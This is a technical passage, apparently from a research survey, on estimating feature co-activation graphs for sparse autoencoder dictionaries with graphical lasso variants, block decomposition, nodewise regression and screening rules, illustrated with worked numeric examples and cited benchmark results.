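Chance alone can produce that many links. Among the million rare features in the earlier example, about 500 million pairs fire together once by chance, which gives each pair a correlation of about 0.001. The usual formula would set λ to about 0.0002, so all these pairs would be linked. Features would have about 1,000 links each on average, and nearly all of them would form one component. With λ between 0.001 and 0.002, a link requires two joint firings. About 250,000 pairs fire together twice by chance, which gives an average of half a link per feature, just below the point where a giant component appears.

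Real features are not linked at random, however. Strong correlations tend to form tight groups: if A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. If every pair in a group of 100 features is linked, the group has 4,950 links, although 99 would be enough to connect it. A covariance graph can therefore have far more than one link per feature without a giant component. Two papers give some evidence of such groups in language models. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports that features in GPT-2 small fire together in clusters, and *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* uses joint firing to find groups of features for particular countries and for relations between facts.

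Hubs have the opposite effect. A single feature with links to a tenth of the dictionary puts that tenth into one component. Dense features are the likely hubs, but how many links they have depends on λ. An on–off feature that is active on 40 per cent of tokens can reach a correlation of 0.01 only with features that fire more than about once in 15,000 tokens. For a correlation of 0.001, the limit is about once in 1.5 million tokens, so the feature could have links to much of a large dictionary.

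Giant components are common in practice. Tan and colleagues say that single linkage often gives one large component and many very small ones, and *A Component Lasso* (2013) describes single-linkage clusters as long and stringy. Atchadé and colleagues analysed the same 4,718 genes from various tissues as in the table above, but with a lower penalty, about 0.16. One component contained 4,709 of the genes, and each of the other nine formed its own component.

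They also simulated data from sparse graphs and chose λ so that the solution had about ten non-zero entries per row. The largest component contained 967 of 1,000 variables, 4,924 of 5,000, and 8,670 of 10,000. With 10,000 variables, splitting reduced the time for one of their solvers from 922 to 612 seconds, a much smaller gain than on the colon data. These graphs are sparse, and about as dense as a feature graph would have to be to be interesting. A sparse graph usually has a giant component unless its edges are concentrated within groups.

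### When memory chooses the penalty

We can break up a giant component by raising λ. Mazumder and Hastie suggest using the smallest λ at which every component is small enough for one machine to handle. This λ is easy to find by adding links from strongest to weakest and stopping just before a component becomes too large. For the two larger gene datasets, they used values of λ close to the point where the largest component reaches 500 genes.

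They defend high penalties by arguing that the estimates would otherwise be too noisy, since these datasets have far more genes than samples. This argument is good for 295 samples and 24,481 genes, but weaker for an SAE, where a billion tokens may be available and the common features fire often enough to support a much lower λ.

Choosing λ this way also makes the graph depend on the hardware. Two teams could use the same dictionary and the same text and report different edges because one had a machine with more memory. The higher penalty also applies to every pair, not just those in the component that was too large, so it removes edges from small groups that would have fitted easily. Tan and colleagues criticise the graphical lasso for using one number to determine both the groups and the edges within them, because a solution with many groups then usually has very few edges in each.

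None of this matters if a λ chosen on statistical grounds, for example by cross-validation, already gives small enough components. If it does not, one can avoid raising λ by using a solver that can handle the giant component whole, or by cutting the component at its weakest links, which changes the answer.

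## What is lost when blocks are cut that do not separate exactly?

If a giant component is too large for any available solver, we can still divide its features into blocks, run the graphical lasso on each block and fill the rest of Θ with zeros. Some pairs of features in different blocks will have correlations above λ, so the result is no longer the graphical lasso solution, and the size of the error depends on where we cut.

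### How a cut changes the graph

Let A be the features in one block and B all the others. Θ_AA is the part of Θ with rows and columns in A, Θ_AB is the part with rows in A and columns in B, and so on. The cut sets Θ_AB to zero, which removes every edge between A and B.

The cut also changes the edges inside the block. A solver that works on A alone uses only the covariances among the features in A. With unlimited data and no penalty, it inverts that part of the covariance matrix, and the result is not Θ_AA but

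Θ_AA − Θ_AB Θ_BB⁻¹ Θ_BA

The extra term can be non-zero for any two features in A joined by a path running outside the block. In the simplest case, they share a neighbour in B.

For example, take three features with

Θ = [[1, 0, −0.4], [0, 1, −0.4], [−0.4, −0.4, 1]]

Suppose features 1 and 2 each have a partial correlation of 0.4 with feature 3 and none with each other, and the precision matrix has ones on its diagonal. Cutting off feature 3 subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from every entry of the matrix for features 1 and 2, which becomes [[0.84, −0.16], [−0.16, 0.84]]. Their partial correlation is now 0.16 / 0.84, or about 0.19, instead of 0, so the cut adds a false edge between them as well as removing their two true edges to feature 3.

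The value 0.19 correctly measures how features 1 and 2 are related given only the other features in their block. This block has no other features, so 0.19 is their marginal correlation. The smaller the blocks, the closer we get to a graph of marginal correlations, which is what we wanted to avoid.

This false edge comes from the cut, although the graphical lasso can also produce false edges without any cuts, as in the chain A–B–C. With exact correlations and λ at 0.1, the graphical lasso finds only the two true edges when run on all three features. When run on features 1 and 2 alone, it joins them with a partial correlation of 0.08.

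If features 1 and 2 have no edge between them but each has a partial correlation of ρ with feature 3, leaving feature 3 out of their block gives them a false partial correlation of ρ² / (1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.1 this is only 0.01, so cutting weak edges mostly loses only those edges. But the effect grows with more shared neighbours, and twenty outside features, each with a partial correlation of 0.1 with both features and no edges among themselves, produce a false partial correlation of 0.25. A single outside feature with edges to m features in the block also adds a false entry for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so cutting off hubs is especially harmful.

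The extra term can also cancel a true edge. Suppose a general feature fires on 1 per cent of tokens, and two specific features each fire on 0.1 per cent, always with the general one and never with each other. Given the general feature, the two specific ones have a partial correlation of about −0.11. If the general feature is put in another block, this becomes −0.001, which is too small to survive any realistic penalty. The estimate then loses the edge showing that the two specific features exclude each other, even though they are still in the same block.

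### Choosing blocks by clustering

Hsieh, Dhillon and colleagues (2012) used approximate cuts in *A Divide-and-Conquer Procedure for Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation* because giant components in their data meant that exact splitting saved little time.

The method scores a division by summing the squared excess, (|Sᵢⱼ| − λ)², over every cut pair with |Sᵢⱼ| above λ. It looks for blocks that have a low total and are balanced in size. To find them, it computes the leading eigenvectors of a rescaled matrix of these squared excesses and groups the features with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This takes no longer than about one step of a typical solver. The graphical lasso then runs on each block with the original λ.

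The block solution is also the exact solution of a modified problem, in which each cut pair has its own penalty, equal to λ or |Sᵢⱼ|, whichever is larger. That is just high enough for the exact splitting rule to apply. If these penalties are close to λ, the two solutions should be close too. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, provided the excesses are not too large, the distance between the solutions is at most a constant times the square root of the total score. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries.)

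This constant is large, however. It grows in proportion to the number of features, and it also grows as either solution gets closer to singular. In the three-feature example with λ = 0.1, the bound is about 17, while the actual distance is 0.66. The bound is a reason to choose blocks with a low score, but it is too loose to estimate the error usefully, and it does not show which edges are wrong.

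Hsieh and colleagues measured how much their cuts removed by also solving the full problem and calculating how much of the sum of squared off-diagonal entries in Θ fell inside the blocks.

| Data | Variables | Samples | Share inside blocks, higher λ | Share inside blocks, lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in leukaemia | 1,255 | 72 | 91% | 84% |
| Temperatures around the globe | 10,512 | 1,464 | 87% | 65% |
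| Share prices | 3,724 | 300 | 96% | 87% |
| Simulated groups | 20,000 | 200 | 98% | 93% |

Random blocks kept only about 25 per cent. Clustering the full solution, which one could not do in practice, was at most 6 percentage points better than the paper's method. So the clustering is good, and most of the remaining loss comes from the data not dividing neatly. Lowering λ makes this worse, and a large sample of tokens would allow lower values of λ.

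These percentages probably overstate how well the method finds edges. Squaring gives most of the weight to strong entries, so the share of edges lost could be considerably higher. The measure also does not count false edges inside the blocks.

### Treating the blocks as part of the model

Cutting can improve the graph when data are scarce, because forbidding edges between groups may remove more false edges than true ones. The cluster graphical lasso of Tan and colleagues applies this idea by replacing single linkage with average or complete linkage, which merge two groups according to the average or the weakest correlation between their members. It then runs the graphical lasso on each group with a separate penalty, so a giant component can be broken up without using a high λ inside the groups.

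To choose the number of groups, Tan and colleagues hide some entries of the correlation matrix, cluster the variables using the rest, and predict the hidden entries from the averages within and between groups. They pick the smallest number of groups for which the predictions are about as accurate as with the next larger number.

The cluster graphical lasso provably recovers the correct edges with high probability in large samples, under conditions on the strength of the edges and correlations. But the proof assumes that no true edges run between the groups. Simulations that broke this assumption used 200 samples of 100 variables in two equal groups. When 2.5 per cent of the possible entries of Θ between groups were non-zero, the cluster graphical lasso still outperformed the ordinary one. At 10 per cent, it did less well relative to the ordinary one. Given how the data were generated, about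 4 per cent of all true edges ran between groups in the first case and 15 per cent in the second, so the method tolerates only a modest number of cut edges.

The graphs can be much easier to read. On 100 terms from 544 students' web pages, the method put "office", "fax", "phone" and "mail" in a small group of their own, while the graphical lasso with the same number of edges put them in a large tangle. This is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because any method that forbids edges between groups will produce separate groups.

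Devijver and Gallopin (2015), in *Block-diagonal covariance selection for high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models*, choose the blocks by model selection. For each division that exact splitting produces as the threshold varies, they fit a Gaussian with unrestricted covariances inside the blocks and zero covariances between them. They pick the division with the highest likelihood after subtracting a penalty proportional to the number of within-block pairs divided by n. To set the penalty's strength, they increase it until the chosen model suddenly becomes much smaller, then double that value. Finally, they run the graphical lasso in each block with its own λ.

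Their guarantee is that the expected error of the fitted distribution is within a constant factor of that of the best division on the list, plus a remainder of order p log p / n. They point out that it does not cover how well the method selects edges. In simulations with 100 variables, 70 samples and 15 true blocks, the method found the blocks more accurately than average linkage did, even though average linkage was given the correct number of blocks. Its edges were also more accurate than those from the graphical lasso or the cluster graphical lasso. But no true edges ran between the blocks, so these simulations do not show what happens when a cut removes true edges.

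On 200 genes measured in 69 people, the method left 140 genes on their own and put at most 18 in a block, which reduced the number of pairs to estimate from 19,900 to 283. The blocks are this small partly because the sample is small. The penalty shrinks as the sample size grows, so with a billion tokens the method would tend to produce much larger blocks and might well return the giant component we were trying to break up.

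### Cutting only at bridges

A bridge is a link whose removal splits a component in two. *Learning Large-Scale MTP2 Gaussian Graphical Models via Bridge-Block Decomposition* (Wang, Ying and Palomar, 2023) shows that cutting at bridges need not lose anything, because we can calculate the missing edges afterwards. The theorem applies to a version of the graphical lasso that allows no negative partial correlations and leaves the diagonal unpenalised.

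1. Link every pair of features with Sᵢⱼ above λ.
2. Find all the bridges, which takes time proportional to the number of features plus the number of links.
3. Remove the bridges and solve each remaining block separately.
4. For each bridge, let T = Sᵢⱼ − λ and set Θᵢⱼ to −T / (SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ − T²).
5. Increase the diagonal entries of the features at the ends of the bridges by a similar formula, and set all other entries between blocks to zero.

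In the three-feature example, the marginal correlation is 0.44 between feature 3 and each of the other two, and 0.19 between features 1 and 2. With λ at 0.2, the only links are 1–3 and 2–3, and both are bridges. The formula gives each link a partial correlation of 0.23, which is lower than the true 0.4 because of the penalty, and correctly leaves features 1 and 2 without an edge. With λ at 0.1, features 1 and 2 are also linked, which completes a triangle, so there is no bridge to cut.

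The rule is exact because ruling out negative partial correlations also makes every fitted covariance Wᵢⱼ nonnegative. Two unlinked features in different blocks have Sᵢⱼ of at most λ, so Sᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ is also at most λ, which is all that optimality requires for such a pair. The ordinary graphical lasso also requires that Wᵢⱼ not exceed Sᵢⱼ by more than λ. The same formulas give its solution if every pair in different blocks meets both limits and the resulting matrix is positive definite, but Wang and colleagues consider the limits hard to verify in most practical cases.

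Forbidding negative partial correlations is a serious drawback for SAE features, because it would delete the negative edges that mutual exclusion, splitting and absorption can produce. Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption of no negative partial correlations roughly holds for their satellite data on crops, where about 90 per cent of the edges in an ordinary graphical lasso were positive. We have no such reason to expect it to hold for the features in an SAE dictionary.

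The method made existing solvers between 10 and 10,000 times faster on simulated graphs, and at least 1,000 times faster on the crop data, which had 24,000 variables. With 20,000 simulated variables, finding the blocks took about two seconds, while the solvers alone did not finish in 10,000 seconds. However, one of the two types of simulated graph was a tree, where every edge is a bridge. In a random graph with an average of two links per feature, removing the bridges shrinks the largest block from about 80 per cent of the features to 47 per cent. With three links per feature, it shrinks from 94 to 77 per cent. Tight clusters of features that fire together would contain few bridges, so the gain for a feature graph could be small.

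### Checking the cut pairs

We can find where the block solution fails without solving the full problem. By the same reasoning as for exact splitting, it violates the optimality conditions at the cut pairs with |Sᵢⱼ| above λ and nowhere else.

Listing these pairs takes at most one pass over S. If the list is empty, the cut was exact. Otherwise, any block with no features on the list is still exact, because none of its features has a link outside the block. We can keep those blocks and work on the others, for example by merging the blocks with the largest violations between them and solving again.

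However, the list can include pairs that are not lost edges. Hsieh and colleagues show that adding one entry to Θ between two blocks can make all the covariances between them non-zero. With 1,000 features in each block, a single lost edge could put up to a million pairs on the list. The list may also omit some lost edges. In the earlier example, A and C are uncorrelated but each has a correlation of 0.6 with B. If A is in one block and B and C are in another, then with λ at 0.1 the list contains A–B but not A–C, although the full solution has both edges.

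The list also omits false edges inside blocks. In the three-feature example with λ at 0.1, it contains the pairs 1–3 and 2–3, each about 0.34 above the limit, but not the false edge between 1 and 2. We have to infer that this edge is doubtful from the fact that features 1 and 2 are both listed with feature 3, which is outside their block.

### Starting a full solver from the blocks

The graphical lasso has only one solution, so a solver that converges will reach it from any valid starting point. A full solver started from the block solution (a warm start) will restore the edges lost in the cut and remove the false ones the cut created, so the choice of blocks then affects only the running time.

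Hsieh and colleagues designed their method for this purpose. On the temperature data, a full solver took more than 10 hours from its usual starting point and 1 hour from the warm start, including the time spent solving the blocks. Splitting the variables in half makes the block stage at most four times faster than solving the whole problem. Using more blocks saves more time at first but gives a worse starting point. Their fastest version therefore splits the variables repeatedly, solves the smallest blocks, and merges them in stages.

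Treister, Turek and Yavneh (2016), in *A Multilevel Framework for Sparse Optimization with Application to Inverse Covariance Estimation*, tested this kind of warm start with a different solver and much larger problems. All the methods they compared reached nearly the same objective value and number of non-zero entries. On simulated data with about 500,000 variables and their lowest penalty, the warm start cut the time from 53 hours to 11.

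The results on gene activity were less consistent, with the warm start faster in ten of twelve tests and slower in two. In one of the slower tests, with 21,775 genes, it took 1,457 seconds instead of 1,017. The matrix grew to 1.4 million non-zero entries along the way, although the final solution had fewer than 300,000. Treister and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to poorly conditioned solutions, whose largest eigenvalue is hundreds of times their smallest. Near-duplicate features in a dictionary would have the same effect if λ is small. In 23 of the 24 tests on simulated and gene data, starting from the blocks was also slower than the paper's own method, which starts from a small set of promising pairs.

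A warm start does not help if no solver can handle the whole component, which may be why we cut it in the first place. (Clustering has another use in the million-variable solver of Hsieh, Sustik and colleagues, in *BIG & QUIC*, where it reduces repeated computation without cutting any edges.)

Wang and colleagues suggest a correction that takes less computation for graphs with few bridges. We cut the graph with any clustering method, solve the blocks, and apply the bridge formula to every link between blocks as if it were a bridge. The result can serve as a starting point or as an approximate answer. In the three-feature example with λ at 0.1, this restores both lost edges at the same strengths as in the full solution. But it leaves the false edge at 0.08, because the correction changes only the diagonal inside the block.

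### Overlapping blocks

We can prevent false edges by giving each block a margin. To find the edges of a core group of features, we add all of their neighbours to the block as the margin, solve the block, and keep only the core's rows of Θ. The core has no edges to anything outside the enlarged block, so its rows in Θ_AB are zero, and so are its rows in the extra term Θ_AB Θ_BB⁻¹ Θ_BA. With unlimited data and no penalty, the core's edges are exactly right, including those to the margin. Only edges between two margin features can be wrong, and we take those from the blocks where these features belong to the core.

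In the three-feature example, a block with features 1 and 2 as its core would have feature 3 as its margin, and the false edge would disappear.

We do not know the neighbours in advance. We could use the features linked to the core, but this misses neighbours whose marginal correlation with it is small. For instance, if A is in the core, this would miss C in the example where the two are uncorrelated. Adding the features linked to these features in turn would include C, through B, but margins grow quickly in a dense graph. With a penalty, the margin would also no longer guarantee an exact match with the full solution.

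None of the four methods for choosing blocks described above uses such margins, so their results do not show how wide a margin would have to be. The solver that Treister and colleagues used gives some idea of the extra computation a margin would require. It updates 256 columns of Θ at a time, and each group also needs the columns of W for all its neighbours. They cluster the columns to keep these neighbourhoods small, but a few dense columns can make a neighbourhood almost as large as the whole problem, and those cases have to be handled separately. A core containing a hub would have the same problem. The smallest possible core is a single feature, and solving its block without a penalty amounts to regressing that feature on its neighbours.

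## What does regressing each feature on the others gain and lose?

Instead of guessing a feature's neighbours, we can regress it on all the other features and let a penalty choose among them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) proposed this method, the nodewise lasso, in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*. (A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of its coefficients.)

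### One regression per feature

Let xᵢ be the standardised activations of feature i over n tokens. The nodewise lasso picks the coefficients βᵢⱼ that minimise

(1/2n) ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |βᵢⱼ|

where both sums run over all the other features. The first term is the error in predicting feature i, and the second sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are the estimated neighbours of i.

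With unlimited data and no penalty, the coefficients are

βᵢⱼ = −Θᵢⱼ / Θᵢᵢ

so a coefficient is zero exactly when the entry in the precision matrix is zero. The variance of the prediction error is 1/Θᵢᵢ, so one regression gives a whole row of Θ. In the chain A–B–C, regressing A on the others gives a coefficient of 2.22 / 2.78 = 0.8 for B and 0 for C. Computing partial correlations directly from their definition would take two regressions for every pair of features, while this takes one for every feature.

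The regressions need not be linear. Shrivastava and Chajewska list methods for gene networks that use random forests or boosted trees. Logistic regression is an option for features treated as on or off. But the link to Θ holds only for linear regression.

Each pair of features appears in two regressions, and one may give a non-zero coefficient while the other gives zero. The AND rule draws an edge if both coefficients are non-zero, and the OR rule draws one if either is. For example, suppose A and C are uncorrelated, B has a correlation of 0.6 with A and 0.3 with C, and λ is 0.125. The regression for A gives C a non-zero coefficient, but the regression for C gives A a coefficient of zero. The true partial correlation between A and C is −0.24, so the OR rule correctly draws an edge that the AND rule misses. With noisy data, the OR rule also draws more false edges than the AND rule.

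### What separate regressions gain

Each regression can run without the results of the others, so a thousand machines can finish about a thousand times as fast as one. We can also study a single feature by running only its regression, whereas the graphical lasso has to solve at least that feature's whole component.

On one processor, the nodewise lasso saves a modest amount of time. The graphical lasso solver of Friedman and colleagues also solves a lasso regression for each variable in turn, but it replaces the sample covariances among the predictors with its current fitted covariances, W, and repeats until W converges. On problems with 100 to 400 variables, it took only about three times as long as the nodewise lasso. For an SAE dictionary, the memory saving matters more, because each nodewise regression needs only the rows of S for its target and the features it has selected, not all of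 W.

The nodewise lasso can also find a better graph. In the chain A–B–C, the graphical lasso joins A and C at every λ below 0.62, even with exact correlations. In the nodewise regression for A, B gets a coefficient of 0.8 − λ, which leaves a residual whose covariance with C is 0.64 − 0.8(0.8 − λ) = 0.8λ. C would get a non-zero coefficient only if this covariance exceeded λ, and 0.8λ is always smaller. The nodewise lasso therefore returns the correct chain at every λ below 0.8.

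*High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* (2008) gives another example, a diamond of four variables. Variables 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of ρ with both 1 and 4. Every pair has an edge except 1 and 4. The nodewise lasso can recover this graph when ρ is below 0.5, but the graphical lasso fails above about 0.23, whatever the sample size. The paper leaves open whether the nodewise lasso always has the weaker requirements. *High-dimensional Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation using Greedy Methods* (2011) reports that a greedy algorithm can recover the same graph for ρ up to about 0.71.

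Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the nodewise lasso on simulated data with 1,000 variables, 600 samples and 1,747 edges, each with a partial correlation of 0.245. It found 1,109 of the edges and added only two false ones. When tuned to give the same number of edges, the AND and OR rules had 907 correct edges in common. In a separate test, adding a little long-tailed noise raised the share of false edges from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent under one rule and from 4.8 to 5.2 per cent under the other. This is mildly reassuring about non-Gaussian data, but Gaussian variables with a little added noise are very different from features that are almost always zero.

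### What they give up

The regressions do not define a single precision matrix. We can convert each into a row of Θ, but the penalty makes the two estimates for a pair differ. In the chain with λ at 0.1, the regression for A puts the A–B entry at −1.89 and the regression for B puts it at −1.84, while the true value is −2.22. Averaging the estimates makes the matrix symmetric, but not necessarily positive definite. If it is not positive definite, it does not describe any Gaussian distribution, so we cannot compute a likelihood to compare graphs on held-out text. Joint pseudolikelihood estimators remove the asymmetry by fitting all the regressions together.

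This matters little if we only want a list of edges, but it matters more for prediction. On the 11 proteins, Friedman and colleagues found that the graphical lasso predicted held-out data clearly better than the nodewise lasso when the penalty was small.

Each regression may also need its own penalty. Cross-validation is a common way to choose it, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the penalty giving the best predictions can give the wrong graph. In their example, one pair of variables is correlated and all the others are independent. With that penalty, the probability of a wrong neighbourhood approaches 1 as the data and the number of variables grow. This happens because a few useless predictors with tiny coefficients hardly affect the predictions, while a penalty large enough to remove them shrinks the useful coefficient so much that the predictions get worse.

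They suggest a larger penalty, which limits the probability of joining two separate components of the true graph. For 131,072 standardised features, a billion tokens and a 5 per cent limit on that probability, the formula gives a λ of about 0.00022. This is almost the same as the worst chance correlation calculated earlier for a dictionary of this size, and it is too low for rare features for the same reason. The penalty also doesn't limit the number of false edges within a component.

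### When the regressions find the right neighbours

Let N be the set of true neighbours of feature i, and Σ the true covariance matrix. The most restrictive requirement is irrepresentability, which says that for every feature j outside N,

|Σⱼ_N Σ_NN⁻¹ sign(βᵢ_N)| < 1

To check this condition, we regress j on the neighbours of i, flip the sign of each coefficient whose neighbour has a negative effect on i, and add up all the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that if it falls outside this range for any j, then at the penalties their theory requires, the probability of avoiding false neighbours goes to zero as the sample grows. The condition always holds when the graph has no cycles, so it holds for the chain.

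Families of SAE features can easily violate this condition. Suppose that four rare, narrow features never fire together, fire equally often, and between them cover half of the tokens on which a broad feature fires. Each has a correlation of about 0.35 with the broad feature. If a target has positive edges to all four narrow features and none to the broad one, the total for the broad feature is 4 × 0.35, or about 1.4. This exceeds 1, so the lasso gives the target a false edge to the broad feature. One coefficient on the broad feature can partly replace the four narrow ones, which reduces the penalty. More data does not remove the false edge. With m such narrow features covering a share c of the broad feature's tokens, the total is √(mc), and the condition fails once c exceeds 1/m.

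Near-duplicate features cause a related problem. The data barely determine the edges of a variable that can be predicted almost perfectly from the rest, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that there are no such variables.

The true edges must also be strong enough. If the number of neighbours grows no faster than n^κ, the theory requires every true partial correlation to be at least

δ n^(−(1−ξ)/2), with δ > 0 and ξ > κ

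This minimum falls as the sample grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. A feature with more neighbours therefore needs stronger edges.

Finally, there must be enough data. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, shows that for independent Gaussian predictors the lasso succeeds with high probability when n is above roughly

2s log(p − s) + s + 1

and fails below it, where s is the number of true neighbours. Correlated predictors change the factor of 2. With 20 neighbours, the formula gives about 490 samples for 131,072 features and 710 for 34 million. These numbers are useless as a guide for SAE features, because most features would not fire even once in 710 tokens.

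The 2008 paper on the diamond compares the sample sizes that are sufficient to recover the whole graph. They grow with d for the nodewise lasso and with d² for the graphical lasso, where d is the largest number of neighbours any node has. The difference would be large for hubs, though the paper suggests that the square may be an artefact of its proof.

### Adapting the penalty to each feature

Chance covariances between a predictor and the prediction error are typically about σᵢ/√n, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error. If the other features explain 99 per cent of a standardised feature's variance, σᵢ is 0.1, and a penalty suited to an unpredictable feature is ten times too large. Standardising does not solve this, because it equalises the features' total variances but not the variances left after prediction.

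Shen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DROP*, set out several alternatives. TIGER minimises

√((1/n) ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xⱼ‖²) + λ Σⱼ |βᵢⱼ|

Taking the square root has the same effect as multiplying λ by the estimated σᵢ, so one value of λ can suit every feature. The scaled lasso does much the same by estimating σᵢ together with the coefficients.

CLIME estimates each column Θᵢ of the precision matrix directly. It minimises the sum of the absolute entries of Θᵢ, subject to every entry of SΘᵢ − eᵢ being at most ζ in absolute value, where eᵢ is column i of the identity matrix. This is a linear programme, and a cut-off then removes small entries from the solution. A related method, SCIO, replaces the constraint with a quadratic objective. Both methods treat columns separately, so they parallelise as well as the nodewise lasso, and their estimates can be just as asymmetric.

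If S is exact, no entry of the CLIME estimate is wrong by more than ζ times the largest row sum of |Θ|. For the chain this sum is 9, so with ζ at 0.1 the error is at most 0.9. A cut-off at 0.9 then keeps both true edges, which have entries of −2.22, and removes any false ones. This guarantee does not require irrepresentability. But two features with a correlation of 0.99 have a row sum of about 100 even with no other features present, so near-duplicates weaken this guarantee too.

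*LARGE* (Nguyen and Basu, 2026) estimates σᵢ² for each variable while running the graphical lasso and sets that variable's penalty in proportion to the estimate. It estimates σᵢ² by adding predictors to a regression until the improvement is no longer statistically significant, so the user chooses a significance level instead of λ.

They compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random true edge above a random absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The results below are for 300 variables.

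| True graph | Samples | LARGE | TIGER | Graphical lasso, cross-validated | Penalised partial correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 300 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Band | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Random | 300 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Random | 500 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hubs | 300 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Hubs | 500 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

LARGE does best when there are few samples. Hubs are difficult for every method. With 100 variables and 500 samples, penalising partial correlations did slightly better on hubs, scoring 0.87 against 0.84.

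The benefit is probably smaller for standardised features than in these simulations. The variables came in three groups, with diagonal entries in Θ of 10, 1 and 0.5. In the band graph the groups differ only in scale, so standardising would have made them identical. The regressions in LARGE are no longer independent, since they all share W. LARGE sometimes failed to converge, and Nguyen and Basu had to loosen the stopping rule tenfold for 300 variables. For a large dictionary, TIGER or the scaled lasso is easier to use, because both fit each regression separately and adapt the penalty within it.

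### Keeping only the most correlated candidates

With millions of features, regressing each one on all the others takes a lot of computation. One shortcut is to regress each target feature on only the k features most correlated with it, say k = 1,000.

The theory behind this is called sure screening. Luo, Song and Witten (2014), in *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models*, keep every pair whose sample correlation exceeds a threshold and prove that the kept pairs include all the true edges with high probability, even when p grows exponentially with n. The proof assumes that every true edge has a marginal correlation of at least order n^(−κ), for some κ below 1/2, but it does not require irrepresentability.

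In their simulations with 200 variables and 1,000 samples, a threshold designed to let through one in a thousand absent edges missed 23 to 34 per cent of the true edges. A threshold that let through half of the absent edges still missed 5 to 7 per cent. Many of the true edges were weak, so edges with hidden marginal correlations do not account for all the misses.

Luo and colleagues argue that the screen works well as an estimator on its own. They split 90 people's gene measurements into two halves. When the screen and the graphical lasso disagreed about an edge in one half, the screen's edges reappeared more often in the other half. With about 18,500 edges per graph, the graphical lasso on the other half found 233 of the edges that only the screen had found in the first, and 155 of those that only the graphical lasso had found. But this comparison measures whether edges reappear, and a strong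 indirect correlation reappears as reliably as a direct one.

The assumption about marginal correlations can fail completely. Take three features with

Θ = [[1, 0.25, −0.5], [0.25, 1, −0.5], [−0.5, −0.5, 1]]

Features 1 and 2 have a partial correlation of −0.25, and each has a partial correlation of 0.5 with feature 3. Inverting Θ gives a marginal correlation of about 0.45 between feature 3 and each of the others. The marginal correlation between features 1 and 2 is exactly 0, because their direct negative relation cancels the positive one through feature 3.

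A regression of feature 1 on both other features gives feature 2 a coefficient of −0.25, but a pairwise screen discards feature 2 before the regression because it is uncorrelated with feature 1. Raising k hardly helps, because if most of 131,072 features are also uncorrelated with feature 1, feature 2 has less than a 1 per cent chance of being among the top 1,000. More tokens don't help either. Discarding feature 2 also distorts the remaining edge by lowering the standardised coefficient of feature 3 from 0.56 to 0.45.

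Exact cancellation is a special case, but SAE features can come close. In the earlier family of one general and two specific features, the two specific features have a partial correlation of −0.11 but a marginal correlation of −0.001. In a large dictionary, many unrelated pairs could have sample correlations larger in magnitude than this marginal correlation.

Component splitting keeps features 1 and 2 together because both are linked to feature 3 at any λ below 0.45. The graphical lasso then finds the edge between them if λ is below about 0.11, and the nodewise lasso finds it if λ is below about 0.14.

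However, splitting into components is not exact for the nodewise lasso. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, and feature 3 has correlations of 0.09 with feature 1 and −0.09 with feature 2. With λ at 0.1, feature 3 has no links in the thresholded correlation graph, but the nodewise lasso still selects it as a predictor of feature 1. Subtracting 0.4 times feature 2 from feature 1 leaves a remainder whose covariance with feature 3 is 0.126, which is above λ.

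### Screening without losing edges

A safe rule discards a feature only when its coefficient is certain to be zero. Let λmax be the target's largest absolute correlation with any other feature. The simplest safe rule for standardised features discards feature j if

|Sᵢⱼ| < λ − (λmax − λ) / λmax

In the cancellation example, the rule discards feature 2 only when λ is above 0.31, well above the 0.14 at which the edge appears. But the rule helps little when correlations are weak. If λmax is 0.1, it cannot discard anything once λ is below about 0.09.

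A strong rule discards more features and can occasionally be wrong. *Strong rules for discarding predictors in lasso-type problems* (2010) introduced the idea for solving a regression at a series of decreasing penalties. After solving at λ_old, let r be the prediction error for each token. At the next penalty, λ_new, the rule discards feature j if

|xⱼᵀr| / n < 2λ_new − λ_old

This is correct as long as the covariance between xⱼ and the prediction error changes no faster than λ. In the cancellation example it changes 0.45 times as fast, so the rule never discards feature 2 when it should be in the model. The pairwise screen fails because it uses correlations with feature 1 itself. The cancelled relation shows up in what is left of feature 1 after subtracting feature 3's contribution, which is what the strong rule uses.

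We can correct the rule's mistakes by fitting the model, checking every discarded feature, putting back any that violate the optimality conditions, and repeating until none do. The final solution is then the same as without screening. *The Strong Screening Rule for SLOPE* (2020) describes this procedure for a relative of the lasso. For the lasso, a discarded feature violates the conditions if |xⱼᵀr| / n is above λ. Strong rules rarely need these repairs. The 2010 paper found no errors in four test scenarios, and *Hybrid safe-strong rules for efficient optimization in lasso-type problems* (2017) cites further studies in which they were rare. The 2017 paper also warns that the check is slow when there are many features. Features discarded by a safe rule do not need checking, which is a reason to combine safe and strong rules.

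The repair also works after a crude screen. Suppose we keep only feature 3 as a candidate for feature 1, with λ at 0.1. The first fit gives feature 3 a coefficient of 0.35, and the prediction error has a covariance of −0.155 with feature 2. Since this exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, we add feature 2 and fit again. The new coefficients are 0.38 for feature 3 and −0.07 for feature 2, which restores the edge between features 1 and 2.

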